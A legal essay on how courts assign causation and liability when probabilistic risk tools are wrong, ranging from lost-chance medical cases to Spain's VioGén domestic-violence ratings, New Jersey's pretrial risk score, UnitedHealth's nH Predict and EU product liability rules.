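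Courts can also reach different results depending on whether they consider the links together or separately. Suppose there was a 70% chance that the operator would have evacuated and, independently, a 70% chance that this camper would have left when told. The chance of both is 49%. But English courts treat a past fact as certain once it is more probable than not, so a judge who considers each link separately would find both proved and award full damages.

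### Hotson and Gregg

Courts are used to working with probabilities when they assess future harm. If an injured hand may develop arthritis, the judge adds a sum that reflects the risk. When courts decide what would have happened in the past, the usual rule is all or nothing, and two medical cases show its effect. The issue in both was whether treatment would have prevented the harm, since a correct diagnosis would clearly have led to treatment.

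In *Hotson*, a 13-year-old boy fell from a tree and broke his hip. The hospital missed the fracture for five days, and he was left with a permanent disability. Prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding it. Casebriefs' *Hotson v. East Berkshire Area Health Authority* gives his full damages as £46,000, and the trial judge awarded a quarter of that, £11,500. The House of Lords overturned the award in 1987. It reasoned that either enough blood vessels had survived the fall for treatment to work or they had not, and that they probably had not, so he had already lost any chance of recovery before he reached the hospital.

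Malcolm Gregg's doctor told him that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months. Of 100 similar patients, 42 would have survived ten years with prompt treatment and 25 with the delay. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two, because he probably would not have been cured even with prompt treatment.

Lord Nicholls, who dissented, objected that a patient whose chance of recovery fell from 60% to 40% could get compensation, while one whose chance fell from 40% to nothing could not. The rule as he described it is even odder than he suggested, because it compensates the patient with the weaker evidence of causation. Of 100 patients whose chance fell from 60% to 40%, 60 fail to recover, 20 of them because of the doctor, so the doctor is to blame for a third of the bad outcomes. Of 100 patients whose chance fell from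 40% to nothing, all fail to recover, and the doctor is to blame for 40 of those outcomes.

A more accurate version of the rule requires the fault to have more than doubled the risk. *Probabilistic Tort Law* (Pressman, 2026) describes this version as widely accepted in the United States and illustrates it with two product cases. In one, a swine flu vaccine multiplied the risk of a nerve disorder by about 3.4, and the claimant recovered in full. In the other, a contraceptive device raised the risk of a pelvic infection from 3% to between 3.9% and 5.7%, which is less than double, and the claimant recovered nothing.

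### Paying for the lost chance

Many American courts avoid the all-or-nothing result by treating the lost chance itself as the injury. The idea gained ground through *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound* (Dore, 1983), a case about a lung cancer that a hospital found six months late. The delay cut the patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%, and the Washington Supreme Court let his widow's claim go to a jury. Justice Dore's lead opinion relaxed the usual requirement to prove that the hospital probably caused the death. Justice Pearson agreed with the result but kept the usual standard of proof and applied it to the reduced chance of survival, which the widow could prove even though she could not show that the hospital probably caused her husband's death.

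Marshall, in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), adopted Pearson's approach for Massachusetts and set out how to calculate the damages. Her example runs as follows:

1. Find the full damages for the death: $600,000.
2. Find the patient's chance of survival with proper care: 45%.
3. Find the chance that remained after the doctor's mistake: 15%.
4. Subtract: 30 percentage points.
5. Multiply the full damages by the result: $180,000.

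Kimiyoshi Matsuyama's doctor treated his stomach complaints for years without ordering the tests that would have revealed cancer. The jury put full damages at $875,000 and his original chance of survival at 37.5%, and awarded $328,125. The trial judge had not asked the jury to determine what chance of survival remained after the doctor's negligence, so the jury in effect treated that chance as zero. Witnesses had put it between zero and 5%. At 5%, the award would have been $284,375, but the doctor's lawyers had not objected to the omission in time.

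Subtraction can make total damages too low. In Marshall's example, 85 of every 100 patients die, and 30 of them would have lived with proper care. If each of the 85 families receives $180,000, the doctors pay $15.3 million, although the 30 avoidable deaths are valued at $18 million. The total would be right only if the 15 survivors also collected, but survivors rarely sue for a lost chance. The ratio method instead divides the 30 avoidable deaths by the 85 total deaths, which gives 35%, or about $212,000 for each family. Pressman prefers this method, though nearly all the courts that award damages for lost chances use subtraction. The table applies both methods to the decided cases.

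| Case | Chance with proper care | Chance after the fault | Lost chance by subtraction | Share of bad outcomes due to the fault | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Hotson* | 25% | 0% | 25% | 25% | Nothing |
| *Gregg* | 42% | 25% | 17% | 23% | Nothing |
| *Herskovits* | 39% | 25% | 14% | 19% | Claim could go to a jury |
| *Matsuyama* | 37.5% | 0% (assumed) | 37.5% | 37.5% | $328,125 |

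### Whether courts should pay for chances

Patients value a 40% chance of living and pay heavily for treatment that offers less. If the law ignores that chance, a doctor who neglects a patient already more likely than not to die will never owe damages for the death. English courts also compensate people for lost chances outside medicine. A solicitor who misses a deadline pays for the client's lost chance of winning a lawsuit, even if the client would probably have lost. In 1911, a court compensated a woman for the chance she lost by missing the final selection in a beauty contest.

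Lord Hoffmann answered that Gregg's disease, unlike a lottery, had a definite course, whether or not anyone knew it, and that the burden of proof exists to decide cases where the facts can't be known. That is a coherent account of what happened inside one patient, but it doesn't address the point about neglect, because the doctor had only the probabilities to go on when deciding how much care to take.

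Baroness Hale, who voted with Hoffmann, raised the more practical objection that almost any claim for an injury can become a claim for the lost chance of avoiding it. If claimants could choose between the two, they would recover in full when the chance was above 50% and in part when it was below, which she called "heads you lose everything, tails I win something". If courts paid by percentage in every case, someone with a 90% chance of keeping a leg worth £100,000 would get £90,000 instead of the full sum. Most claimants would be worse off, and every trial would need more expert evidence. Pressman accepts the reduction and argues for percentages throughout the law of negligence and defective products, because full payment at 90% makes the defendant pay for the 10% chance that the harm would have happened anyway. His argument is stronger on accuracy, but Hale's objection about the cost of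 trials still stands, especially for small claims.

Pressman lists 24 American states that allow some version of a claim for a lost chance, including New York and Wyoming. A 2015 survey counted 17 that had rejected it. Maryland's highest court rejected it again in 2022. *Mohr v. Grantham* (Owens, 2011) extended Washington's rule to cover disabilities as well as deaths. French courts have long compensated a lost chance, including in medical cases. Canada's Supreme Court refused to do so in 1991. A New South Wales court accepted such a claim in 2004, but the High Court of Australia rejected the approach for medical injuries in 2010.

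Even courts that award damages for a lost chance usually do so only in medical negligence cases. Marshall limited *Matsuyama* to those cases partly because medicine has reliable survival statistics and partly because doctors undertake to give patients the best chance they can. A flood service that sells warnings to campsites makes a similar promise and may have better statistics, so her reasons would apply more easily to it than to a free public flood map.

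### Ninety victims of one tool

A doctor's mistake usually harms one patient, but a fault in a forecasting tool can affect everyone who relies on it. Suppose a careless developer's tool understates the flood risk to 1,000 campers, and floods injure 90 of them. Tests on similar nights show that correct figures would have triggered evacuations that spared 40 of the 90, but nobody can tell which 40. Each victim had a 44% chance of being spared, so all 90 lose under the ordinary more-likely-than-not rule, and the developer pays nothing for the 40 injuries that correct figures would have prevented.

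If each injury is valued at €100,000, the developer has caused €4 million of harm and pays nothing. If correct figures would have saved 46 of the 90 victims instead of 40, each victim's chance of being saved would have been 51%. All 90 would then win, and the developer would pay €9 million for €4.6 million of harm.

The ordinary rule produces fewer wrong verdicts, since rejecting every claim is wrong in 40 cases and accepting every claim would be wrong in 50. Errors in unrelated cases partly cancel out, because defendants sometimes pay too much and sometimes too little, but here every error favours the same developer. Hoffmann's reliance on the burden of proof is also less convincing here, because the court knows that the defendant hurt some of the claimants, though not which ones.

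Justice Brachtenbach, who dissented in *Herskovits*, would have objected to any award based on such figures. He imagined a town with three blue cabs, owned by one company, and one yellow cab. If an unidentified cab hits a pedestrian, there is a 75% chance that it was blue, but a rule that accepted this as proof would make the blue company pay for every unidentified accident, including those the yellow cab caused. This is a good objection to full damages, but a much weaker one to an award of 75% of the damages, because over many accidents the blue company would pay about as much as if it had been charged only for the ones it caused.

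### Possible remedies

**Proportional liability** applies that idea to the tool. Each victim receives about €44,400, or 44% of €100,000, and the developer pays €4 million in total, which equals the harm the tool caused. Individual awards are still inaccurate, because 50 people receive money for injuries they would have suffered anyway and the other 40 receive less than half of what they lost.

The method of calculation matters much more here than in most cancer cases. The fault raised the risk to the 1,000 campers from 5% (50 injuries) to 9% (90 injuries). A court that subtracted one risk from the other, as in *Matsuyama*, would find a lost chance of 4 percentage points and award each victim €4,000. The developer would pay €360,000 in total, less than a tenth of the harm the fault caused. Because forecasting tools often produce small probabilities, a legislature that wanted proportional liability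 for them would have to specify the ratio method.

Mishcon de Reya explain that English law can relax the but-for test, through the doctrine of **material contribution**, when several careless parties contribute to one harm and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient for it. Suppose an operator averages three developers' flood tools, and each developer's carelessness makes its tool show 4% instead of 20%. Correcting two tools would raise the average to 14.7%, but correcting one would raise it only to 9.3%, still below the operator's threshold, so each developer could say that its own mistake made no difference. The doctrine would stop all three from escaping liability, and the UK taskforce sees no reason in principle why it could not apply to AI. It does little for the 90 victims, because their developer's fault decided the outcome for 40 of them and contributed nothing to the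 other 50 injuries.

A closer precedent is *Fairchild* (2002), in which workers developed an asbestos cancer after several employers had exposed them to the dust. None could prove which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, but the Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk. Whittaker notes that the taskforce lists this exception among the ways English law can deal with difficult AI cases. The tool clearly increased the risk to all 90 campers. But in *Gregg* the Lords refused to extend *Fairchild* to a patient whose own illness might have caused the harm, and a court could refuse to extend it to the campers because the river might have injured them anyway.

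**Reversing the burden of proof** would require the developer to show, for each victim, that a correct forecast would probably have made no difference. This changes the result when evidence is missing or evenly balanced, but not when both sides accept that a correct forecast had less than a 50% chance of preventing the injury. If each person had a 56% chance of suffering the injury anyway, the developer could cite that figure in response to all 90 claims and win every one.

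**Collective actions** let the victims share the cost of experts and show one judge the whole pattern. But combining 90 claims that would each fail is not enough for them to succeed. They would succeed if the court could award damages to the group, €4 million in this case, without deciding what each member had lost. English law already allows such an award in competition cases, where a cartel may have overcharged millions of customers by unknown amounts.

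A regulator who imposes a fine does not need to identify the 40 victims either, and can act before anyone is injured, because a tool's calibration record can already indicate a fault. A fine of €4 million would give the developer the same reason to take care as proportional liability would. But the money would normally go to the state, so a fine works best alongside some compensation for the injured.

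### Logs and disclosure

Under the ordinary rule, a developer can also benefit from keeping poor records. Suppose the developer in the example had stored the inputs to every forecast, and an expert ran the corrected tool on all 90 cases and found a risk above the operator's threshold for 60 victims. If two thirds of operators who receive such a warning evacuate in time, a corrected forecast would have given each of those 60 victims a 67% chance of escape, but it would not have helped the other 30. The expected number saved is still 40, but 60 people can prove their cases and recover in full. The developer would therefore pay €6 million, whereas it would pay nothing if it had kept no logs. Under proportional liability, it would pay €4 million in either case.

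*Hotson* suggests that English courts may not help a claimant who lacks evidence because of the defendant's negligence. The boy in that case lost, even though Lord Hoffmann acknowledged that the hospital's negligent failure to examine him was why he could not show how many blood vessels had survived. Claimants would still need records if courts paid for lost chances. Massachusetts's model jury instructions, *Loss of Chance*, cite a ruling that a jury cannot calculate damages without evidence of the probabilities.

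To test both causal links, an expert needs the inputs, the model version, the number and label shown on the screen, when the user opened the forecast, and what the user did next. The developer has most of this information and the deployer has the rest, while the camper usually has none. English courts can order the parties to disclose relevant documents, but this doesn't help if nobody kept them.

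The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets a court order disclosure once a claimant has made a plausible case. If the developer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, but this does not by itself establish causation. The court must also presume a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a link is likely, though it is unclear whether 44% would count as likely. The developer may rebut either presumption.

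The EU also proposed an AI Liability Directive but has since dropped it, according to Mishcon de Reya. The directive would have let courts presume that a developer's fault had influenced the AI's output. Claimants would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage, so the directive would not have made either link in the campsite case easier to prove.

The EU's AI Act also requires systems that it classes as high-risk to log events automatically, and developers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The high-risk class includes most tools that score people for credit, but probably not a tool that forecasts floods at campsites. Six months is shorter than the three years that the product directive gives an injured person to sue. If a borrower or patient takes a year to discover that a risk score was wrong, the company may have already deleted the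 inputs, unless another rule required it to keep them longer.

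## Developer, deployer or human decision-maker: who answers for a risk score

At the campsite, one operator reads the forecast and decides whether to evacuate. A police or court risk score involves more people. One body writes the formula, someone else fills in the answers, a government decides what should follow a "low" score, and an officer or a judge makes the decision in each case. After a killing, each of them can blame another. Courts in Spain and New Jersey have ruled on killings that followed low scores, with opposite results.

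### Stefany González Escarramán

On 17 September 2016, Stefany González Escarramán went to a Guardia Civil post near Seville with a medical report of her injuries and asked for protection from her husband. VioGén rated her risk "no apreciado" (none detected), then the lowest of its five levels. A judge refused a protection order the same day, and a month later her husband stabbed her to death. Estévez Mendoza quotes the judge's reasons in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*: the spouses contradicted each other, both had reported injuries, the husband had no criminal record, and the officers had rated the risk "no apreciado".

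Her parents and two young sons claimed compensation from the Interior Ministry, which runs VioGén. The Council of State, which advises the Spanish government, recommended rejecting the claim, though four of its members dissented. In 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, a court that hears claims against ministries, awarded the family 180,000 euros. *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (Magro Servet, 2021) reproduces much of the judgment, which relies heavily on the dissenters.

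The judges accepted that the officers had gone through the steps of the protocol, but they objected to the rating itself on two grounds.

The first was that the officers had neglected signs of danger. A doctor had recorded scratches on her neck and chest, a bruise under one eye and a swollen cheek. She had withdrawn an earlier complaint that her husband had threatened her with a knife, and she said he had forced her to have sex. The officers did not look for witnesses, although her children and mother-in-law had been present at the attack. They also did not follow up her account, recorded by the town's equality office, that he had tried to kill his first wife when he was a policeman in the Dominican Republic.

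Some of the evidence dates from after the rating of 17 September. On 22 September the husband walked uninvited into the equality office while staff were interviewing her, and she shook and could barely speak. The Guardia Civil was in contact with the office on 10 October, six days before the killing, and did not change the rating. These events can't show that the original rating was careless, but they are good evidence that it was careless not to revise it.

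### Whether the murder proved the error

The second ground was the murder. The dissenters, in a passage the court adopted, called it an unquestionable fact that was enough alone to show that the rating was incorrect. This reasoning is outcome bias, because an estimate of low risk allows for some attacks. The ministry's manual for officers, Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), describes an assessment as a probabilistic estimate and not a prediction of the future.

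The murder was still evidence that the victim's risk rating was wrong. Suppose 50,000 women have the lowest rating and 10% of those ratings are wrong. If a correctly rated woman has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being killed and a wrongly rated woman has a 1 in 500 chance, about 9 correctly rated women and 10 wrongly rated women will be killed. When a woman with the lowest rating is killed, the probability that her rating was wrong therefore rises from 10% to about 53%. That is a large increase, but a killing by itself is hardly proof that the rating was wrong, and a rating can be wrong even if nobody was careless.

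The European Court of Human Rights has been stricter about avoiding hindsight. In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), a violent father who was under a police barring order shot his son at school. The court held that authorities must make their own thorough assessment of the risk in such cases. But it judged the Austrian authorities' assessment by what they knew at the time, and found no violation by ten votes to seven.

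Spanish law requires the state to compensate people for harm caused by public services, even when the services work normally. The Audiencia Nacional repeated the limits on this rule. Claimants must prove a causal link, and the act of a third party, here the husband, can be enough to release the state. Without these limits, the ministry would have to pay whenever a woman was killed after being assessed, whatever her risk rating. In this case the neglected indicators established the causal link, and the award would be much harder to defend without them.

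The causal link was uncertain too. The judges acknowledged that better protection does not always prevent a murder, but held the ministry liable because recognising the risk could have prevented this one. The family had claimed about 375,700 euros and received 48% of that. The court gave several reasons for the reduction, including that the parents lived abroad, that the police had caused the death only indirectly, and that the killer and the judge had also contributed. It did not present the reduced award as payment for a lost chance. The case did not cover the refusal of the protection order itself, because Spain has a separate procedure for judicial errors.

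### What VioGén's record shows

A New York Times investigation, republished by The Star in 2024, collected most of the public figures on VioGén's accuracy. According to the ministry, about 8% of women rated at "negligible" risk (the newspaper's translation of "no apreciado") and 14% of those rated "low" reported further harm. Since 2007, partners or former partners had killed 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The ministry refused to release their ratings, but the newspaper found 98 of them in reports from a judicial agency, and 55 of those ratings were negligible or low.

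Some later accounts misstate that result. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, repeats a claim that 55 of the 247 had such ratings. The mistake makes the tool look better because it lowers the share from 56% to 22%.

Even the correct figure is weak evidence about calibration, because it gives the share of murdered women who had low ratings, while calibration concerns the share of women with low ratings who came to harm. In 2024, 83% of active cases had one of the two lowest ratings. If officers had assigned ratings at random, about 81 of the 98 murdered women would have had one of those two ratings, but only 55 did. The other 43 came from the remaining 17% of cases, so women with higher ratings were killed nearly four times as often, despite receiving more protection.

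That comparison is rough, because the deaths occurred over many years and the 83% comes from one moment. The ministry adds that some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner. VioGén's designers built it to predict another assault, not a murder. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez (2023), in *Sistemas algorítmicos y prevención de la violencia contra las mujeres*, explain that the ministry added a separate scale for lethal violence only in 2019. They also point out that if police guard a woman rated "extreme" and nobody attacks her, the rating looks like a false alarm even if the protection prevented an attack.

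The 8% and 14% rates are closer to a calibration test, and they show that the two levels were at least in the right order. But they can't be compared with a predicted rate, because no probability was published for either label, and they leave out attacks that women did not report. The label "no detected risk" was still misleading, since one in twelve women given it reported being harmed again.

### The reform of 2025

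The ministry has since abolished the "no apreciado" label. Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), in effect since 30 June 2025, leaves four levels: low, medium, high and extreme. It explains that the label was meant to describe the risk in the general population, and acknowledges that the name seemed not to fit the attacks that followed, some of which were serious.

"Low" is more honest, but merging two levels loses information. If the old groups were equal in size, a judge who once saw either an 8% or a 14% group now sees one group at 11%. The instruction divides "low" in two by whether a court order is in force, not by estimated risk. The level also covers most cases. Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025) counted 104,770 active cases at the end of October 2025, of which 89,006 (85%) were low and 23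 extreme. A year later there were 106,992 cases, 1,046 of them high or extreme, according to Europa Press' *Interior sitúa en 106.992 los casos activos por violencia de género* (2026).

Other changes deal with the failures in Escarramán's case. Officers must try to check the victim's account against other sources, keep "not known" answers to a minimum and finish the assessment before she leaves the station. In cases rated medium or above, the system recommends that the court order a forensic evaluation when certain answers together suggest a danger of very serious or lethal violence. A woman wrongly rated low therefore doesn't get this second check.

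Outsiders still cannot examine how the ministry weights the answers. In November 2026 Spain's transparency council gave the ministry ten days to disclose technical incidents in the old and new versions of the system (Sánchez, 2026, *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*).

### Rodgers v. Christie

In 2017 New Jersey largely replaced money bail with decisions based on risk. Judges there must consider the Public Safety Assessment, a formula from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. It uses nine factors in court records to score the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. On 5 April 2017 police arrested Jules Black, who had a previous conviction, for possessing a gun. A judge released him the next day, allegedly because of a low score. Three days later he allegedly murdered Christian Rodgers, who was 26.

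Rodgers's mother sued the foundation under the state's product liability statute, which imposes strict liability. She argued that the formula was defective because it left out risk indicators such as gun possession. The trial court dismissed her claim in 2019 in the District of New Jersey's *June Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation*, for three reasons:

- The formula was not a product. It was neither a physical object sold commercially nor something similar, like electricity, but "information, guidance, ideas, and recommendations".
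- Free speech law protected it. The judge treated the score as speech and held that tort law could not reach it.
- The judge who released Black had complete discretion to reject the recommendation, and such discretion is an obstacle to showing that the score caused the release.

The Third Circuit agreed in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), but on narrower grounds. It relied on the definition of a product, added that strict liability for distributing ideas "would raise serious First Amendment concerns", and did not rule on causation. The decision is not binding precedent. June Rodgers also did not dispute that the foundation distributed the formula non-commercially, and a company that sells risk scores could not rely on that point.

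The trial judge's view of free speech goes too far. The concern in the legal commentary he cited is about *strict* liability for information, which would punish even careful speakers. It does not follow that a carelessly produced risk score is immune from a negligence claim, any more than a carelessly produced credit rating is. Neither court had to decide this question, because the mother did not dispute that her other claims depended on the product claim.

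### Who chose the cut-off

The two cases divide the same tasks differently:

| | VioGén (Escarramán) | Public Safety Assessment (Rodgers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote the formula | Interior Ministry | Private foundation |
| Supplied the facts | Guardia Civil officers | Court records |
| Decided what each score leads to | Interior Ministry | New Jersey |
| Made the final decision | Officers on police protection, judge on the court order | Judge |
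| Defendant | Interior Ministry | Foundation |
| Basis of the claim | State liability for public services | Strict product liability |
| Result | €180,000 | Dismissed |

Much of the difference in outcome comes from the choice of defendant. The Spanish family didn't have to find out whether the formula or the officers had failed, because the ministry answers for both. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez note that nobody outside the ministry could have found out, because the formula is secret. Rodgers's mother was left suing only over the formula after her claims against two state officials dropped out of the case.

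As a starting point, each body involved should answer for what it controlled. The foundation chose the nine factors, so it should have to explain why it left out gun possession. New Jersey decided what to recommend for each score, so the state should answer a complaint that it released people at too high a risk. The distinction matters because a score can be calibrated even if the cut-off is bad. A government with enough officers to guard 1,000 women may set the cut-off for "high" so that 1,000 women fall above it. "Low" then partly reflects how many women the government can protect, and whoever chose the word has misled a judge who reads it as an estimate of danger.

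Risk labels also reach people their designers did not expect to use them. Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén had rated low risk, obtained a restraining order, but her husband ignored it. Her brother-in-law told the New York Times that he had asked her lawyer for help and was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband killed her seven weeks after her report.

Some Spanish forensic doctors have rejected percentages, even though percentages would be harder to misread. Under guidelines presented to a judicial body in 2011, which Magro Servet reprints, doctors who assess these risks for courts should never express them as percentages.

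### When human review breaks the chain

Developers often argue that a human made the decision. The trial judge in New Jersey accepted this argument for "every case", which is too broad. The foundation designed its formula for judges to use, so a judge who follows a low score is doing what the developer intended. The L'Aquila courts rejected a similar argument about the residents' choice to stay indoors.

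Whether human review breaks the causal chain between a risk score and the resulting harm should depend on how many decisions the score changed. Suppose a faulty formula gives low scores to 100 dangerous defendants. Judges who saw only the files would have detained 60 of them, but judges who also see the scores detain 20. The scores have changed 40 decisions, even though a judge with complete discretion made every one. If the judges would have detained 60 either way, their review has broken the chain. Assuming that review always breaks the chain is also awkward in the United States, because it shifts responsibility from a developer that people can sue to a judge who is immune from damages claims.

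Spanish police accept VioGén's ratings about 95% of the time. Sanz Gallardo concludes that human oversight has become a formality, partly because officers anchor on the first rating they see when interpreting what they hear afterwards. The anchoring is plausible, but the high rate of agreement doesn't prove it, because careful officers would also usually agree with a tool that is usually right. Checking whether officers' changes improved the other 5% of ratings would be more informative. Ujué Agudo, a researcher quoted by the New York Times, suggests that people record their own decision before they see the machine's. That would also leave a record of any decisions they changed after seeing the score.

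The power to override a rating can create liability. The officers in Escarramán's case could raise a rating but not lower it, and García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez argue that they therefore could not use the algorithm as a defence. The state admitted a longer series of mistakes after a father killed Itziar Prats's two daughters, in a case VioGén had rated low. In 2021 the Council of State found errors by police and courts and in the tool. It stressed that officers had used an outdated version when a newer one was available, which is a deployer's fault however good the formula is.

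Two rulings, one on credit and one on hiring, treat the producer of a score as part of the decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a German credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's probability of repaying and lenders "draw strongly" on the figure. The ruling concerns data protection law rather than liability for wrong forecasts, but it prevents the agency from arguing that only the bank makes the decision. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue the maker of screening software for discrimination as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to the software.

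### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The American insurer UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over forecasts that its staff allegedly followed too closely. A subsidiary's tool, nH Predict, compares each patient with earlier ones to estimate how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and UnitedHealth stopped paying for his therapy in a nursing home after 19 days. His family and others allege that the company let the tool's estimates override doctors' judgments. UnitedHealth replies that the tool is only a guide to care and is not used to make coverage decisions.

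The complaint attributes a 90% error rate to nH Predict because about nine in ten appeals against refusals succeed. This figure has the same weakness as the "55 of 98" figure. The complaint also estimates that only 0.2% of patients appeal, so 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals, of which about 180 would succeed. Those appeals reveal little about the other 99,800 refusals, because patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal.

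An accurate forecast could have caused the same harm. If 20 days is the median stay for patients like Lokken, an insurer that stops paying on day 20 stops too early for half of them, even though the forecast is exactly right. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction. For a 20-day stay, that margin is about five hours, which is more precise than any forecast of one person's recovery. The deployer would be at fault for treating the middle of a wide range as a deadline.

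In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law displaced them, but he let two contract-based claims proceed. UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The patients can therefore win by proving that software made those decisions, without having to show that any forecast was inaccurate. The ruling did not decide whether software had made them.

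### Charts, mushrooms and horseradish

Rodgers's mother might have done better if she had sued over a map. In 1964 an airliner crashed while approaching Las Vegas. The numbers on its chart were all correct, but the chart's two drawings of the approach appeared to be on the same scale when one covered 15 miles and the other three. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeal court agreed that the chart was a defective product because pilots rely on the drawings. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court held the same publisher liable for a chart that accurately reproduced a dangerous landing procedure designed by the government.

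That court reached the opposite result in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people consulted an encyclopedia, picked and ate mushrooms, and needed liver transplants. The judges held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. They compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. They added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product.

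The EU Court of Justice made a similar distinction in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper column mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on an aching joint for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that wrong advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product, because the advice is a service unrelated to the paper it is printed on.

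A flood tool that computes a probability from the current river level is closer to the compass than to the mushroom book, because its user does not weigh an argument and usually cannot check the calculation. The coloured pin on a flood map also resembles the Las Vegas chart, since it can misrepresent a correct number. The Public Safety Assessment is harder to classify. A judge can read its nine factors and disagree with them, as with a book, but the court receives a calculated score, as with an instrument.

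### What a defective probability would be

Even if a court accepts that a risk tool is a product, the plaintiff must still identify a defect in it, and a bad outcome alone is not enough. New Jersey's statute recognises three kinds of defect, and each has an equivalent in a forecasting tool.

A product may depart from its own specification, as a tool does when a software error or an old version produces a different number from the one the formula should give. As with a wrong input, an expert can prove this by rerunning the calculation.

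It may lack adequate warnings, as when a tool shows "low" without any indication of what low means.

A formula may also be badly designed. Rodgers's mother made this complaint, but Black's crime could not prove it. She would have had to compare the formula with an alternative. Suppose 10,000 defendants have low scores and 100 of them go on to commit violent crimes. Adding gun possession to the formula would raise the scores of 500 people, including 15 of those 100. The revised formula would flag 15 more violent offenders, but it might also lead judges to detain 485 people who would have harmed nobody. Whether the original design was defective depends on how a court weighs the 15 against the 485.

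European law can already deal with defects that show up only in statistics. In the *Boston Scientific* case (2015), a maker of pacemakers and implanted defibrillators had found that certain groups of its devices had an abnormal risk of failing. The EU Court of Justice held that every device in such a group could be treated as defective, without proof that the particular one was faulty. By analogy, if floods follow 14% of the occasions when a tool forecasts a 5% risk for tributaries, a camper there could argue that the tool is defective without proving the correct risk for a particular night, but would still have to prove causation.

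### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product whether or not it uses AI, so VioGén's lack of machine learning would not matter. But the directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and gives the content of media files and e-books as examples.

Courts will have to decide whether a figure such as "5%" is information or part of a product. If a meteorologist writes the figure in an online column, it is information, as in *Krone*. If an app calculates it wrongly because of a bad model, the better view is that the software is defective, since producing that number is its function. The preamble supports this view by treating some continuous data services, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, as components of a product. It is unclear how to classify a flood map that a company calculates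 on its own computers and publishes as a picture.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Nobody is entitled to expect that a 5% risk will never materialise, so a flood after a 5% forecast should not be enough to prove a defect. But when a product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must take into account any failure to do so. A developer therefore takes on more risk of liability by advertising its model as a flood alarm than as a flood forecast.

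The directive also conflicts with part of the reasoning in *Rodgers*. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the developer's liability. If the campsite operator carelessly ignored a misleading label, the camper could still recover full damages from the developer.

The coverage is narrow in other ways. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. The injured camper can claim, but the operator cannot claim for ruined caravans, nor can a loan applicant claim for a refusal or an investor for losses. The product must also be supplied commercially, which probably excludes a system a ministry builds for its own police.

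Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft of a new product liability act in September 2025. If a state misses the deadline, claimants cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. Software that was on the market before that date may come under the new rules if a later update substantially changes it.

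The directive does little about deployers. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue them, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The liability of a hospital or bank that misuses a sound tool therefore depends on national negligence law, which differs between member states.

### American courts and bills

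American courts have become more willing to treat software as a product since *Rodgers*. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

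That distinction is less useful for risk scores. A court can judge some features of a chatbot, such as its age checks, without considering what it wrote, but a risk score has little to judge apart from the number. A claimant would do better to rely on the chart cases, in which the content itself made the product dangerous.

A federal statute could settle who is liable. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. Its definition of AI covers software that uses statistical methods to make predictions or recommendations, which might include a formula like New Jersey's. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. That would leave a gap in cases like nH Predict, where the plaintiffs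 allege that staff relied too rigidly on an unmodified forecast.

### England without strict liability

In England, strict product liability probably does not cover standalone software, so a claimant normally has to prove that someone was careless. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took this view in a statement of July 2026, which is persuasive but does not bind courts. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the product liability rules. A British developer that sells its tool in the EU will be subject to the stricter rules there anyway.

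The claimant must show that the deployer itself was careless, because a deployer is not liable for a model's mistakes in the way that an employer is liable for an employee's. It therefore matters which version of the model a police force or hospital ran, whether it tested the cut-offs, and what it told staff about overriding them, all of which it can establish from its own records.

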